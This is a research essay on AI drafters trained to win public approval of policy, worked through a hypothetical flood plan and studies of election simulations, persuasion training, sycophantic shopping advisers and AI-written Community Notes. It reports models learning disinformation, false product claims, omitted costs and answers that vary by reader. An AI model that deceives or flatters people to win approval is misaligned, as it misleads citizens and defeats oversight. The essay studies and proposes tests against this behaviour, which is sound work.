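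The main weakness of the election result is that all the voters were language models, which may favor populist or invented claims either more or less strongly than people do. El and Zou tested human preferences only for Llama's sales pitches, where people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The graders were also language models, though human evaluators checked their accuracy. Koster and colleagues also trained on simulated voters, but those voters had learned from the votes of real players, and real players then judged the outcome.

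The training was also brief, with a single pass over statements for about a thousand candidates. The results therefore don't show whether a drafter that learned from voters for years would keep getting worse or level off. El and Zou report that the bad behaviour appeared even when they told the models to stay truthful, so an operator shouldn't rely on such an instruction.

### Training a model to change people's minds

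*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 human participants, whereas the election experiment had no human audience. The researchers measured how well 19 language models could persuade participants on 707 political issues. They had trained some of the models specifically to persuade, and they checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

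Training after the initial stage made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 10 points, one with a 51% gain would move it by about 15. The methods worked by getting models to find and use information quickly, but where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims systematically less accurate.

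Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that rewarding a model for its effect on real people's political views can make it less accurate. But it measures persuasion rather than approval. A participant may warm to a policy and still vote against it, and a resident may accept a flood plan without changing her mind about anything. The training also rewarded persuasion directly, whereas a policy drafter might win acceptance by proposing a better plan.

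Even so, the way these models persuaded people is a problem for the common remedy of giving residents more information. Information about a flood plan should help residents judge it, but less so if the drafter supplies the information and earns a reward when they agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization played a smaller role, which suggests that a drafter wouldn't need to tailor its arguments to each resident to sway them.

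### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the closest thing in public use to an approval-optimizing drafter. The notes are short corrections, usually with links to sources, that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers propose and rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other support it, so a note that appeals to only one political side tends to fail.

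*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, having only people rate the notes, and using the ratings to improve the AI writers. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The arrangement resembles Harrington's two assemblies, one proposing and the other deciding, except that people can still propose notes too.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, which their company, SpaceXAI, operates. It combines all three routes by which approval can shape a drafter:

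- Training: one of its two writing models, a version of the company's Grok, learned from data on which notes people had found helpful.
- Selection: each writing model produces up to three candidates, and the system keeps the one that another model expects raters to like best. Further models discard notes that seem likely to fail.
- Replacement: X lets AI writers with better records publish more. A writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes counted. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500.

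The system also chooses which posts to write about, using a model that predicts which ones will attract a successful note. It skips most of the others. In the largest feed, 17.1% of posts pass this filter. The feed included 73.4% of the posts on which human-written notes succeeded before filtering and 55.8% afterwards, so the system skips some posts that people successfully corrected. A policy drafter that could also choose its subjects could improve its acceptance rate by avoiding contentious ones such as flood defences.

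After publishing a note, the system monitors its ratings and may delete it once it has three, if it predicts the note will fail. A drafter that could withdraw plans this early would have few rejections on its record. Miller and colleagues account for this by counting deleted notes as low quality, and deletions also count against the writer's hit rate.

In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters judged helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. It clearly succeeded at winning approval. The evaluation covers approval, speed, reach and the use of raters' time, but it does not show whether the notes were true.

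How AI-written Community Notes perform against human ones depends heavily on which notes researchers compare. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes to the public between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The AI and human notes covered different posts, and AI writers could work only on posts that users had already flagged. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They found that 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes.

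However, the AI's notes usually arrived later and had less time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings instead, they found that people of all political leanings rated the AI's notes higher on average. The advantage was about 10 points out of 100 among moderates and smaller towards the extremes, especially on the right. The AI's notes also did slightly better when the researchers counted only raters who had judged every note on a post.

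Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, which roughly show what they were rewarding. They more often credited the AI's notes with good sources and neutral language. Independent ratings of the websites cited also found the AI's sources somewhat more reliable. But critics called the AI's notes incorrect about as often (24.0% of critical ratings) as they did human notes (22.6%). They were more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI's advantage therefore came with better sourcing and a more neutral tone, but these reasons give no sign that its notes contained fewer errors. Raters may also be wrong about whether a note is incorrect, so their reasons can't replace a check of the facts.

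Li and Bakker's AI writer used X's model of rater preferences to filter its notes, but they did not train it on ratings. Their results are therefore better evidence about AI writing in general than about the effects of training on approval.

Raters did catch some obvious errors. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that raters rejected an AI note that said events in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended. Another note wrongly claimed that a video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved that note either, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet he later deleted. Likewise, voting against a bad policy draft doesn't undo the effects of publishing it for comment.

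Errors that raters can't easily recognize are more worrying. *Everything that could go wrong with X's new AI-written community notes*, a news article about the plan, reports that X's researchers warned of them. If helpfulness ratings don't perfectly track accuracy, the researchers wrote, polished but misleading notes could become more likely to pass, and better models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of sampled notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes before any AI writer was learning from the ratings. By Goodhart's law, ratings may track accuracy less well once AI writers are trained to earn them, so only a new audit could show whether approval and accuracy still go together.

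Requiring agreement between opposing sides protects against partisan flattery, but not against a mistake both sides share or an omission neither side notices. For example, if residents on a hill and residents by a river disagree about who should pay for an embankment, both groups might still approve a plan that doesn't mention payment.

### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

Approval rose in all of these cases, so the table compares what else happened and what the judges knew.

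| System | Who judged | What the judges could know | What the system could vary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic AI (Koster and colleagues) | Players, after ten rounds under each rule | Everyone's contributions and payouts | How it shared a fund | A popular rule that kept the fund large |
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | Group members, on reading the statements | Their own opinions | The content and wording of a statement | Preferred to human mediators; accuracy not measured |
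| Moloch's Bargain (El and Zou) | AI voters, on reading two statements | The statements alone | Claims about a candidate | 13 to 15 more statements with disinformation per thousand |
| Persuasion training (Hackenburg and colleagues) | People whose opinions the models tried to change | What they already knew and what the model told them | Arguments and factual claims | More persuasion, less accuracy |
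| Community Writer (Miller and colleagues) | Volunteers with opposing views | The post, the note and its sources | Which posts to correct, and the text and sources of notes | 52% of helpful notes; accuracy not measured |

Outcomes were best where voters had experienced the results and the system had no influence over what they knew, and worst where voters relied mainly on the system's own claims. The Habermas Machine and the Community Writer fall in between, because their judges could compare the text with something the system hadn't written. At least until the first bills arrive, the flood plan that omits the levy is most like the campaign statements.

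Five cases can't establish that these features made the difference, because the cases differ in too many other ways. Democratic AI had experienced voters, but it also had real people and real money, and it involved no text. The campaign experiment involved text but had no experienced voters, real people or real money. If the campaign statements had gone to human voters with access to the biographies, the disinformation might have disappeared or become subtler.

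The researchers also looked for different things. El and Zou, as well as Hackenburg and colleagues, checked for false claims and found more of them. The endorsement figures for the Habermas Machine and the Community Writer have no comparable check, so these systems may look better partly because their evaluations focused on approval. Democratic AI's clean record on deception means little because the system couldn't make statements.

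A proper test would change one feature at a time. Researchers could train two copies of the same drafter on residents' votes about the same flood works. One group of residents would see only the draft, and the other would also receive the engineers' price list. If only the first copy learned to omit the levy, the difference in what residents were told would be the likely cause.

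## What the findings predict for drafts written to be accepted

Predictions about a drafter that optimizes for approval have to be based on studies of systems built for other tasks. In the table, "experiment" means that researchers have observed the behaviour in a model trained for approval, but not in one that drafts policy. "Extrapolation" means that the prediction goes beyond what those experiments have shown.

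| Prediction | Basis | Sign in the flood plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts repeat citizens' mistaken beliefs about causes and costs | Experiment for replies to individuals, extrapolation for a text that everyone reads | The plan blames upstream farmers if the town does, and blocked drains if the town blames those |
| 2. Delayed, dispersed or technical costs drop out of the text | Experiment for drawbacks in general, extrapolation for which costs go first | Later drafts still mention next month's road closures but not the levy or the upkeep of the floodgates |
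| 3. Wording grows vague where citizens disagree | Extrapolation, with some evidence against it | "Every household pays £150" becomes "households contribute fairly" |
| 4. Justifications become more convincing without the policies improving | Experiment, though critics dispute the best-known one | Acceptance of the full text rises, but acceptance of a bare list of works and charges does not |
| 5. Explanations differ between groups, and the least critical readers get the worst ones | Experiment with simulated users, extrapolation for residents | A chatbot mentions the levy to sceptical residents but not to trusting ones |
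| 6. Objections lead to new wording instead of a new policy | Extrapolation, mainly from human drafters | Objectors come round although the works, the charge and the list of payers stay the same |

### An ordinary assistant as the baseline

A council that asks a general-purpose chatbot for a draft may get a sycophantic one, because the model may have learned to flatter users in its earlier training. But the chatbot has never learned which policy texts win votes, and it is most likely to flatter the official who typed the request. If that official blames the floods on upstream farmers, the draft may do the same, even though most residents know the farmers aren't the cause. Training a model on whether residents accept its drafts would instead favour whatever the residents believe.

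Ordinary assistants already show some of the predicted faults. When *Machine Bullshit* tested five of them on political opinions, the share of answers with weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt raised the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that misled with true statements from 0% to 19%. These models are now old, but the results show that a vague or selective draft does not prove that approval training caused the fault. To find the cause, operators would have to compare drafts that the same model wrote before and after training on votes.

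The sycophancy of an ordinary assistant may also do less harm than its frequency suggests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that consulting an AI made people's decisions less polarized on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect on polarization. The paper acknowledges that the balance of benefit and harm could be worse on matters tied to people's identity, as local politics sometimes is. If sycophancy does cause trouble, telling the model to stop may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that the tendency comes from the training objective and that developers therefore have to change that objective.

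### Popular mistakes

Most evidence of sycophancy comes from models answering one person at a time. A policy draft goes to everyone, so repeating a mistaken belief wins over some readers and puts off others. It raises acceptance only if

b × g > (1 − b) × l

where b is the share of residents who hold the belief, g is how much the repetition raises their chance of accepting the draft, and l is how much it lowers everyone else's. Suppose 30% of the town blames the farmers. If the draft agrees with them, their acceptance rises by 20 points, while the other 70% mildly disapprove and their acceptance falls by 5. The draft gains 6 points and loses 3.5. A drafter could therefore pick up a minority's mistake if the majority doesn't much care about it.

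The evidence that approval training makes models more likely to repeat people's mistakes is mixed. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured supportive answers for only a minority of prompts, so a drafter would probably repeat some popular mistakes and correct others. To help distinguish mistakes learned from votes from ordinary errors, the council could survey residents' beliefs before the drafter starts work. Mistakes learned from votes would tend to match residents' mistaken beliefs, while an error caused by an outdated map, for example, would not depend on what residents believed.

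### Missing costs

The evidence that these drafts would leave out costs is stronger. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained on user feedback learned to omit the bad consequences of harmful actions. In their simulation, users who took these actions enjoyed them at first and gave their ratings then, before any harm could appear. Residents who vote on a flood plan years before they finish paying for it are in much the same position.

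In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping advisers on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation. The customers could not see most product details and had to rely on the adviser. *Machine Bullshit* then tested one of these advisers on the cheapest product in each set. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the adviser claimed it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the adviser had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims did.

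The most damaging answers after training were true but misleading. Each was associated with a loss of 0.89 in how well the customer's choice turned out, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before training. Misleading true statements also rose by 57.8% in the shopping task, but by only 4.1% on political questions. The adviser had trained on shopping, not politics, so the smaller figure shows limited spillover and provides little evidence about a drafter trained directly on political votes.

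No experiment has compared early costs with late ones, or concentrated costs with dispersed ones. The prediction that drafts will omit delayed, dispersed and technical costs first rests on what readers are likely to notice. Residents would wonder why a plan left out next month's closure of the main road, but few would look for the cost of servicing a floodgate in year fifteen. Unknown costs may be especially at risk, since the adviser's false assurances in the shopping results increased most where it had no information. An inspector could test the prediction by checking which costs on the engineers' full list each draft mentions. If the drafts omit obvious and obscure costs equally often, the drafter may simply have learned that residents like short texts.

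### Vague wording

Politicians have long used vague wording to hold coalitions together, and a drafter might learn to do the same. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the idea and found no support for it. They measure ambiguity by asking readers whether a policy permits particular cases. If x is the average answer for a case, with 1 for "permits" and 0 for "prohibits", then

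ambiguity of a policy = average of 4x(1 − x) over the cases

Suppose residents read that "households contribute fairly" and have to judge whether this lets the council exempt the hill. If they split evenly, the case scores 1, the maximum. If the text instead reads "every household pays £150" and 95% of them think it rules out an exemption, the case scores 0.19.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure to four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where participants vote on each other's proposals. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous proposals did not win significantly more support across the two main opinion groups in any of the four. More ambiguous statements from the Habermas Machine got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or slightly favourable ones, while the share of people who disagreed changed little.

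This is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't decisive. Language models stood in for human readers, and their ambiguity scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.48) in the one comparison made, on 20 university speech policies. The results are also correlations, so they don't show what would happen if someone made a given proposal vaguer. A drafter that only needs to win a yes-or-no vote also loses nothing when strong supporters become mild ones, since they still vote yes.

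People who draft for approval sometimes try being vague. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for the proposals that won the most support. A language model predicted that support from interviews with 90 people. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only how support was distributed. One student in the second group described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

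Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. The scores-only group's statements were of lower quality (0.35 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), a difference of borderline statistical significance. Statements scored higher for specific terms, reasons and attention to opposing views, and most of the difference came from attention to opposing views. An unclear statement can be popular, but the students who saw only scores wrote statements about as specific as the other group's.

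Training can also make a model's writing more specific. Before training, the model in El and Zou's election experiment only called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", without naming any threat. After training, its text for the same candidate attacked the "radical progressive left". Vagueness is the least well supported of the six predictions, and a drafter might equally learn to be specific about the wrong things.

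### Better arguments for the same plan

The disputed reading experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence for this prediction, and El and Zou give a simpler example from sales. Before training, a model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. Two kinds of training improved the pitch for the same case. One added a claim of "high-quality materials", and the other added a claim that the case was silicone, a material the product description never mentions.

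Unlike a watch case, a flood plan is something the drafter may be able to improve, as the model in the repaired reading experiment improved its answers. The prediction is therefore strongest where engineers have already decided on the flood works and the drafter controls only the text.

To find out whether the policies are improving, the council could show some residents the full draft and others a plain list of works, dates and charges. If training raises acceptance of the full draft but not of the list, the gain comes from the writing. The writing may be helping residents understand a plan they would otherwise have rejected, or it may be misleading them. To tell which, the council would need to know what residents think once they have the facts.

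### Explanations for different readers

This prediction applies only if the drafter also talks to residents individually and learns from their reactions, as a chatbot could. Williams and colleagues trained a model in similar conditions, and it learned to target the small minority of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that all the models it tested, none of them trained on votes, performed worse for people with less education or weaker English, and worst for people with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The paper suggests that raters who know little about a topic may have rewarded answers that confirmed their beliefs, but it also points to biases in the training data. This is only indirect support, because the models date from 2024 and less educated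 users are not necessarily uncritical.

Personalization played a limited role in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, which counts somewhat against the prediction. Inspectors could test it by sending the same questions from test accounts that differ only in how trusting the resident seems. They would have to report the results for each group separately, because an overall average could hide any difference.

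### Answers to objections

When residents object to a plan, the drafter can change the plan or the way it describes it. Rewording is usually easier, and it doesn't risk losing the plan's supporters. The students in the experiment by Ravi and colleagues faced the same choice. Those who saw only support scores mostly softened their language or lowered a figure. Some who heard the interviewees' reasons made more substantial changes, such as a minimum wage with a higher rate for first responders. But they adjusted their wording too, and one said "the less you say, it seems better".

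One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the scoring model "acted like it never existed". If a reward model's score doesn't reflect a real concession, a drafter trained on it has no incentive to make one. A plain accept-or-reject vote has a similar weakness, because the drafter can't learn from it what residents objected to.

This is an extrapolation from a small study of human drafters working in a single session. Rewording is also sometimes the right response, such as when a resident objects because she mistakenly thinks the levy is £150 a month. It would be worrying if objections that correctly describe the plan disappeared after a revision that changed none of its terms.

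### The gap between acceptance and informed acceptance

Inspectors can look for each sign separately, but labelling texts is unreliable. When *Machine Bullshit* asked people to identify misleading language, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. It is easier to ask residents whether they would still accept a draft once they knew what it left out:

acceptance gap = acceptance on reading − informed acceptance

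Liang and colleagues used this kind of measurement in a shopping study with 200 people. Each participant talked to one of two advisers, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. One adviser had been trained on ratings that simulated customers gave immediately, and the other on ratings they gave after learning how their purchase would turn out.

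| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the advisers apart until they learned what they had bought. The drop may not be the same size for a flood plan, which is harder to check than a shopping requirement.

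Suppose the river town's council now compares two ways of paying for the same works. The candid draft, which the model wrote before training on votes, charges each household £150 a year for twenty years, starting next year. The deferring draft, written after the training, promises that nobody will pay anything for five years, but omits that the town will borrow in the meantime and then charge each household £190 a year for twenty years. Each household would pay £800 more in total than under the candid draft. The figures in the next table are also invented.

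| | Candid draft | Deferring draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance on reading | 46% | 61% |
| Informed acceptance | 45% | 38% |
| Gap | 1 point | 23 points |

The gap measures false approval, meaning support that depends on residents not knowing something relevant. The deferring draft wins by 15 points on acceptance alone but loses by 7 once residents have the facts. If adoption takes a majority, the town will also adopt a plan even though informed residents would have passed neither draft.

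The gap is a net figure. A gap of 23 points could mean that 28% of residents withdrew their support and 5% newly gave it. The candid draft's one-point gap could likewise mean that 10% moved one way and 9% the other, perhaps because the draft explained the benefits as badly as the drawbacks. A council should therefore record how individuals change their votes as well as the totals. Whether informed acceptance is the right standard for a policy is a separate dispute, but the gap at least shows how much of a draft's support would remain once residents knew the facts.

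### How a citizen panel would run the test

The panel should consist of residents chosen at random. It might seem cheaper to simulate them, but *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups exaggerate how much people agree. The test would have five steps:

1. The operators collect drafts on the same set of policies from the model before and after training on votes.
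2. Each panel member reads one draft, without knowing which version of the model wrote it, and votes to accept or reject it.
3. The member then receives an information sheet on the plan's benefits, costs, risks and main alternatives. Engineers write it together with supporters and opponents of the plan, and the drafter has no part in it.
4. The member votes again.
5. A separate group reads the sheet before voting for the first time, in case people stick to their earlier vote to seem consistent.

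The sheets need the same format for every draft, because a long list of risks could lower support for any proposal. The candid draft helps test for this. If its acceptance also fell by 20 points, the council should suspect that the sheet caused the drop before it blames the drafter.

A panel of 100 people is large enough to detect a gap like the one in the example. If 100 people read the deferring draft, and 28 withdraw their support while 5 newly give it, the gap is 23 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. But one flood plan can't show what training does in general, because the result might come from a single bad idea in that plan. The operators would have to repeat the test on several dozen policies and see whether the gap is usually wider after training.

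The prediction of false approval would be wrong if the trained drafter's plans kept their extra acceptance after residents had the information. For example, if average acceptance of its plans were 61% on reading and 59% after the information, against 46% and 45% for the untrained model's plans, the gain would shrink only from 15 points to 14. Nearly all of it would be real, and residents would have good reason to keep training the drafter on their votes.

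Other results would be harder to judge. If the trained drafter's plans scored 66% on reading and 52% afterwards, the gap would have grown to 14 points, but informed residents would still prefer them to the untrained model's. The drafter would be writing better plans but also overselling them. The council should therefore publish informed acceptance alongside the gap, since a drafter could also get a gap of zero by writing plans that everyone rejects from the start.

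A small gap is less reassuring if the information sheet is incomplete. If the engineers have also forgotten the upkeep of the floodgates, the panel will approve the plan both times without knowing about it. The council could ask the same people to vote again after the first bills arrive, but the embankment would already be built by then.

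## How citizens judging policy differ from people rating answers

Citizens judging policy and people rating a model's answers do so under conditions that differ in several ways, although the third premise of the argument about drafters is that the conditions are much the same. Some of these differences make a misleading draft less likely to succeed, and others make it more likely.

### Critics before the vote

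Raters usually hear only from the model, but residents can also hear from opposition councillors, a local newspaper and independent engineers, any of whom can point out that the plan doesn't mention the levy. The omission is easy to prove, because anyone can search the text for a price. Public criticism weakens the analogy between residents and raters, provided that somebody checks the plan and residents pay attention.

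Citizens judging a policy may not have media coverage of its results or candid critics to inform them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites research by Berry and Howell on American school boards, whose members lost votes over falling test scores only when the media had made education a prominent issue. Critics may also have voters of their own to please. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who each have private evidence about the best policy. Under certain conditions, they misrepresent that evidence to their colleagues to get a popular policy adopted.

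To test whether critics help ordinary people judge, researchers have staged debates in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person chooses one. A comparison group hears from a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Residents who read only the drafter's text are in a similar position to the comparison group.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could question it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments, including the two in the table, with 507 people in all. They used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten little-known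 scientific and technological developments.

| Study and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser did the most damage when it argued against a judge who was right. In 140 of the sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, the judge began with the correct answer and the adviser defended the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these judges still gave the correct answer at the end. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, debate ended only 4.7 points ahead of the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

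The improvement that Carro and colleagues found is smaller than it looks. They had about half of their participants start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. A group like that can improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. After the debate, more than four in ten people were still wrong.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier results found that debate helped when the debaters could see a source text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A critic of the flood plan would therefore be most useful if the council gave it the engineers' full list of costs.

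The choice of critic matters too. The title finding of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that a town using one model both to draft and to criticize might get a less persuasive critic. Length could also be a problem, since few residents would read three rounds of argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares showing the judge a full debate with showing only the answer and the critic's opening statement. A council could run the same comparison to find out whether a one-page objection printed beside the draft is enough.

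Operators could also use critics during training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit a weak judge. A critic rewarded for getting drafts rejected might learn to frighten residents about good plans.

### Many readers of one text

Everyone in the town reads the same published plan, so one resident who spots an omission can tell the rest. This makes the plan safer than a chatbot's replies, which only the person asking sees.

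Counting many votes can also cancel out individual mistakes, but only if people are right more often than not. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but this falls to 16% if each person's chance is 45%.

Carro and colleagues combined their participants' answers into small-group votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when the researchers gave confident people more weight. Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides, since individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate and simple voting added only about one point. Discussing the question afterwards didn't help.

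If a plan doesn't mention the levy, the omission misleads every resident who reads it, so their mistakes will not be independent. A larger turnout would make the result more decisive but not better informed.

### The cost of studying a plan

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to study politics, because a single vote almost never decides the outcome. Economists call this rational ignorance. A resident who cares only about her own household would compare

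value of studying = chance that her vote decides × gain from the better result − cost of studying

Suppose 5,000 other residents vote, and the better result is worth £1,000 to her. If each of the others is equally likely to accept or reject the plan, the chance that they tie and her vote decides the result is about 1.1%, so her careful vote is worth about £11. If each has a 52% chance of accepting, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 5,000, and her careful vote is worth about 20p. The evening she would spend reading the engineers' report is worth more to her than that.

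Citizens may judge even less carefully than raters because they have less to gain from judging well, and this strengthens the analogy. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators extra for correct judgments, and a shopper who trusts bad advice ends up with the wrong product. But a resident gets the same flood plan however carefully she reads it.

Some residents will read the plan anyway, out of interest or duty. Others can follow a newspaper or a neighbour they trust, and Healy and Malhotra note that many political scientists think such shortcuts let poorly informed voters choose sensibly. Rational ignorance therefore makes residents more dependent on critics. Residents also depend more on critics because a drafter may have processed every engineering report and past vote, while they see a few pages.

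Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that if voters can only accept a proposal or keep the status quo, whoever writes the proposal can get the option they like best among those a majority prefers to the status quo. A town with no flood defences might therefore accept an embankment far more expensive than the one its residents would have chosen.

### Too few votes to train on

Votes on policy would accumulate far more slowly than ratings of chatbot answers. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train an adviser for each of their tasks. A council that asked residents to compare two plans every month would need more than 800 years to collect as many. Even if thousands of residents voted each time, the operators would learn mostly about that one pair of plans. Real votes could help a council choose between drafts or decide whether to replace a drafter, but they would provide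 little data for training one.

Operators could add feedback from simulated citizens, as Liang and colleagues did for all their training data. The drafter would then receive as much feedback as a chatbot, but from voters who may not react as residents do. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that imitated people with different backgrounds and beliefs about Covid-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A drafter trained on such judges might learn to avoid errors that real residents would never notice.

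Other simulations underestimate how much debate helps people judge correctly. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate had improved human judgments, but it left the model's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.3% before and 50.8% after. When the model had a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A drafter trained on voters like these would learn that it gains nothing by explaining the facts to mistaken people.

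### Politicians who choose the popular policy

Elected politicians also depend on the approval of people who can't check everything they do. Economists and political scientists call it pandering when a politician chooses a popular policy despite believing that another would be better for the public. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole analysed when this happens.

In their model, an official chooses between two actions. Voters believe that the popular one is right with probability p, which is at least one half, while the official knows which is right. She may or may not share the voters' goals. She gains G from taking the action she prefers and R from each term in office, and β is the weight she gives to the next term. Her decision depends on

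δ = β(G + R) ÷ G

This compares the value of another term with the value of acting on her own judgment now. If δ is above 1 and voters can't learn how her decision turned out before the election, she always takes the popular action. If δ is below 1, she does what she prefers. When G is 10 and β is 0.9, she panders if the rewards of office are worth more than about 1.1.

Let p be the probability that voters make the right decision, and π the probability that an official shares their goals. Over two terms, voters can expect 2p right decisions if they decide everything themselves, 2π if they appoint an official they can't remove, and p + π if they elect one who panders. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.8, these come to 1.2, 1.6 and 1.4. In her first term, the pandering official does what a referendum would have done, so voters get no benefit from her knowledge during that term.

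A drafter trained only on acceptance has nothing in its score that corresponds to G, the official's wish to do what she thinks best. Taken literally, the model predicts that such a drafter would always propose whatever residents already believed in. But a real drafter would also have habits from earlier training, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model would preserve some of them. Those habits could sometimes lead it to depart from what residents believe, as a politician's own convictions can.

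Maskin and Tirole also argue that politicians who expect to pander have less reason to pay for research into a policy's effects and more reason to pay for opinion polls. The operators of an approval-optimizing drafter could face the same temptation, because predicting residents' votes better may raise acceptance more than surveying the river better. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that their model may exaggerate how wasteful spending on polls is, since it assumes that public opinion reveals nothing about the right policy.

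### When voters find out in time

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a related model in 2001, in which leaders want to appear competent. A leader who learns that the popular policy is wrong may pander, depending partly on whether voters are likely to see the consequences before the election. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) explains that an unpopular choice needs more evidence in its favour than a popular one, so a leader in doubt is safest choosing the popular policy if that evidence is unlikely to arrive in time.

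A simplified calculation applies this to the river town. Suppose the council renews a drafter's contract if residents discover that its plan was right, or if they discover nothing and the plan was popular. Let c be the probability that the unpopular plan is right, and q the probability that residents find out before the renewal. Then

chance of renewal after the unpopular plan = q × c

chance of renewal after the popular plan = 1 − q × c

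The unpopular plan is the better bet only if q × c exceeds 50%. If c is 80%, q must be above 62.5%. But a flood with a one-in-fifty chance each year has only about an 8% chance of happening during a four-year contract. Residents would soon get the first bill for the levy, but might wait decades to find out whether the embankment was worth the money.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, even officials who badly want to stay in office choose the right action if voters are likely enough to learn the truth before the next election. When that likelihood is moderate, most officials follow their own judgment, but those who don't share the voters' goals sometimes pander. This pandering benefits voters because it stops officials from pursuing aims that voters would reject.

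Secrecy about costs has a similar effect in *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics* (2014), a later model by the same economists. Officials spend money on interest groups to show that they share the groups' concerns. This makes the public deficit worse when voters don't know how inclined an official is to spend and can't see how the spending affects the deficit. With enough transparency, the official may show restraint instead. A flood plan that conceals its borrowing by charging no levy for five years relies on the same lack of transparency.

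Politicians don't always need to pander. In the model by Canes-Wrone and colleagues, a leader can sometimes even gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and wrong. A later study by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, reported by Newswise, found that US presidents were most likely to take unpopular positions when their approval ratings were well above or below average; a president who is far ahead can lose some support and still be ahead.

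A drafter scored on its share of acceptances gains from every extra vote, even after its plan has a majority. Operators could instead give the same score to any plan that wins a majority. A plan with 70% support could then mention the levy without lowering its score, as long as it still passed. The drafter would still be under pressure to omit unpopular details from plans near 50%, such as the river town's candid draft.

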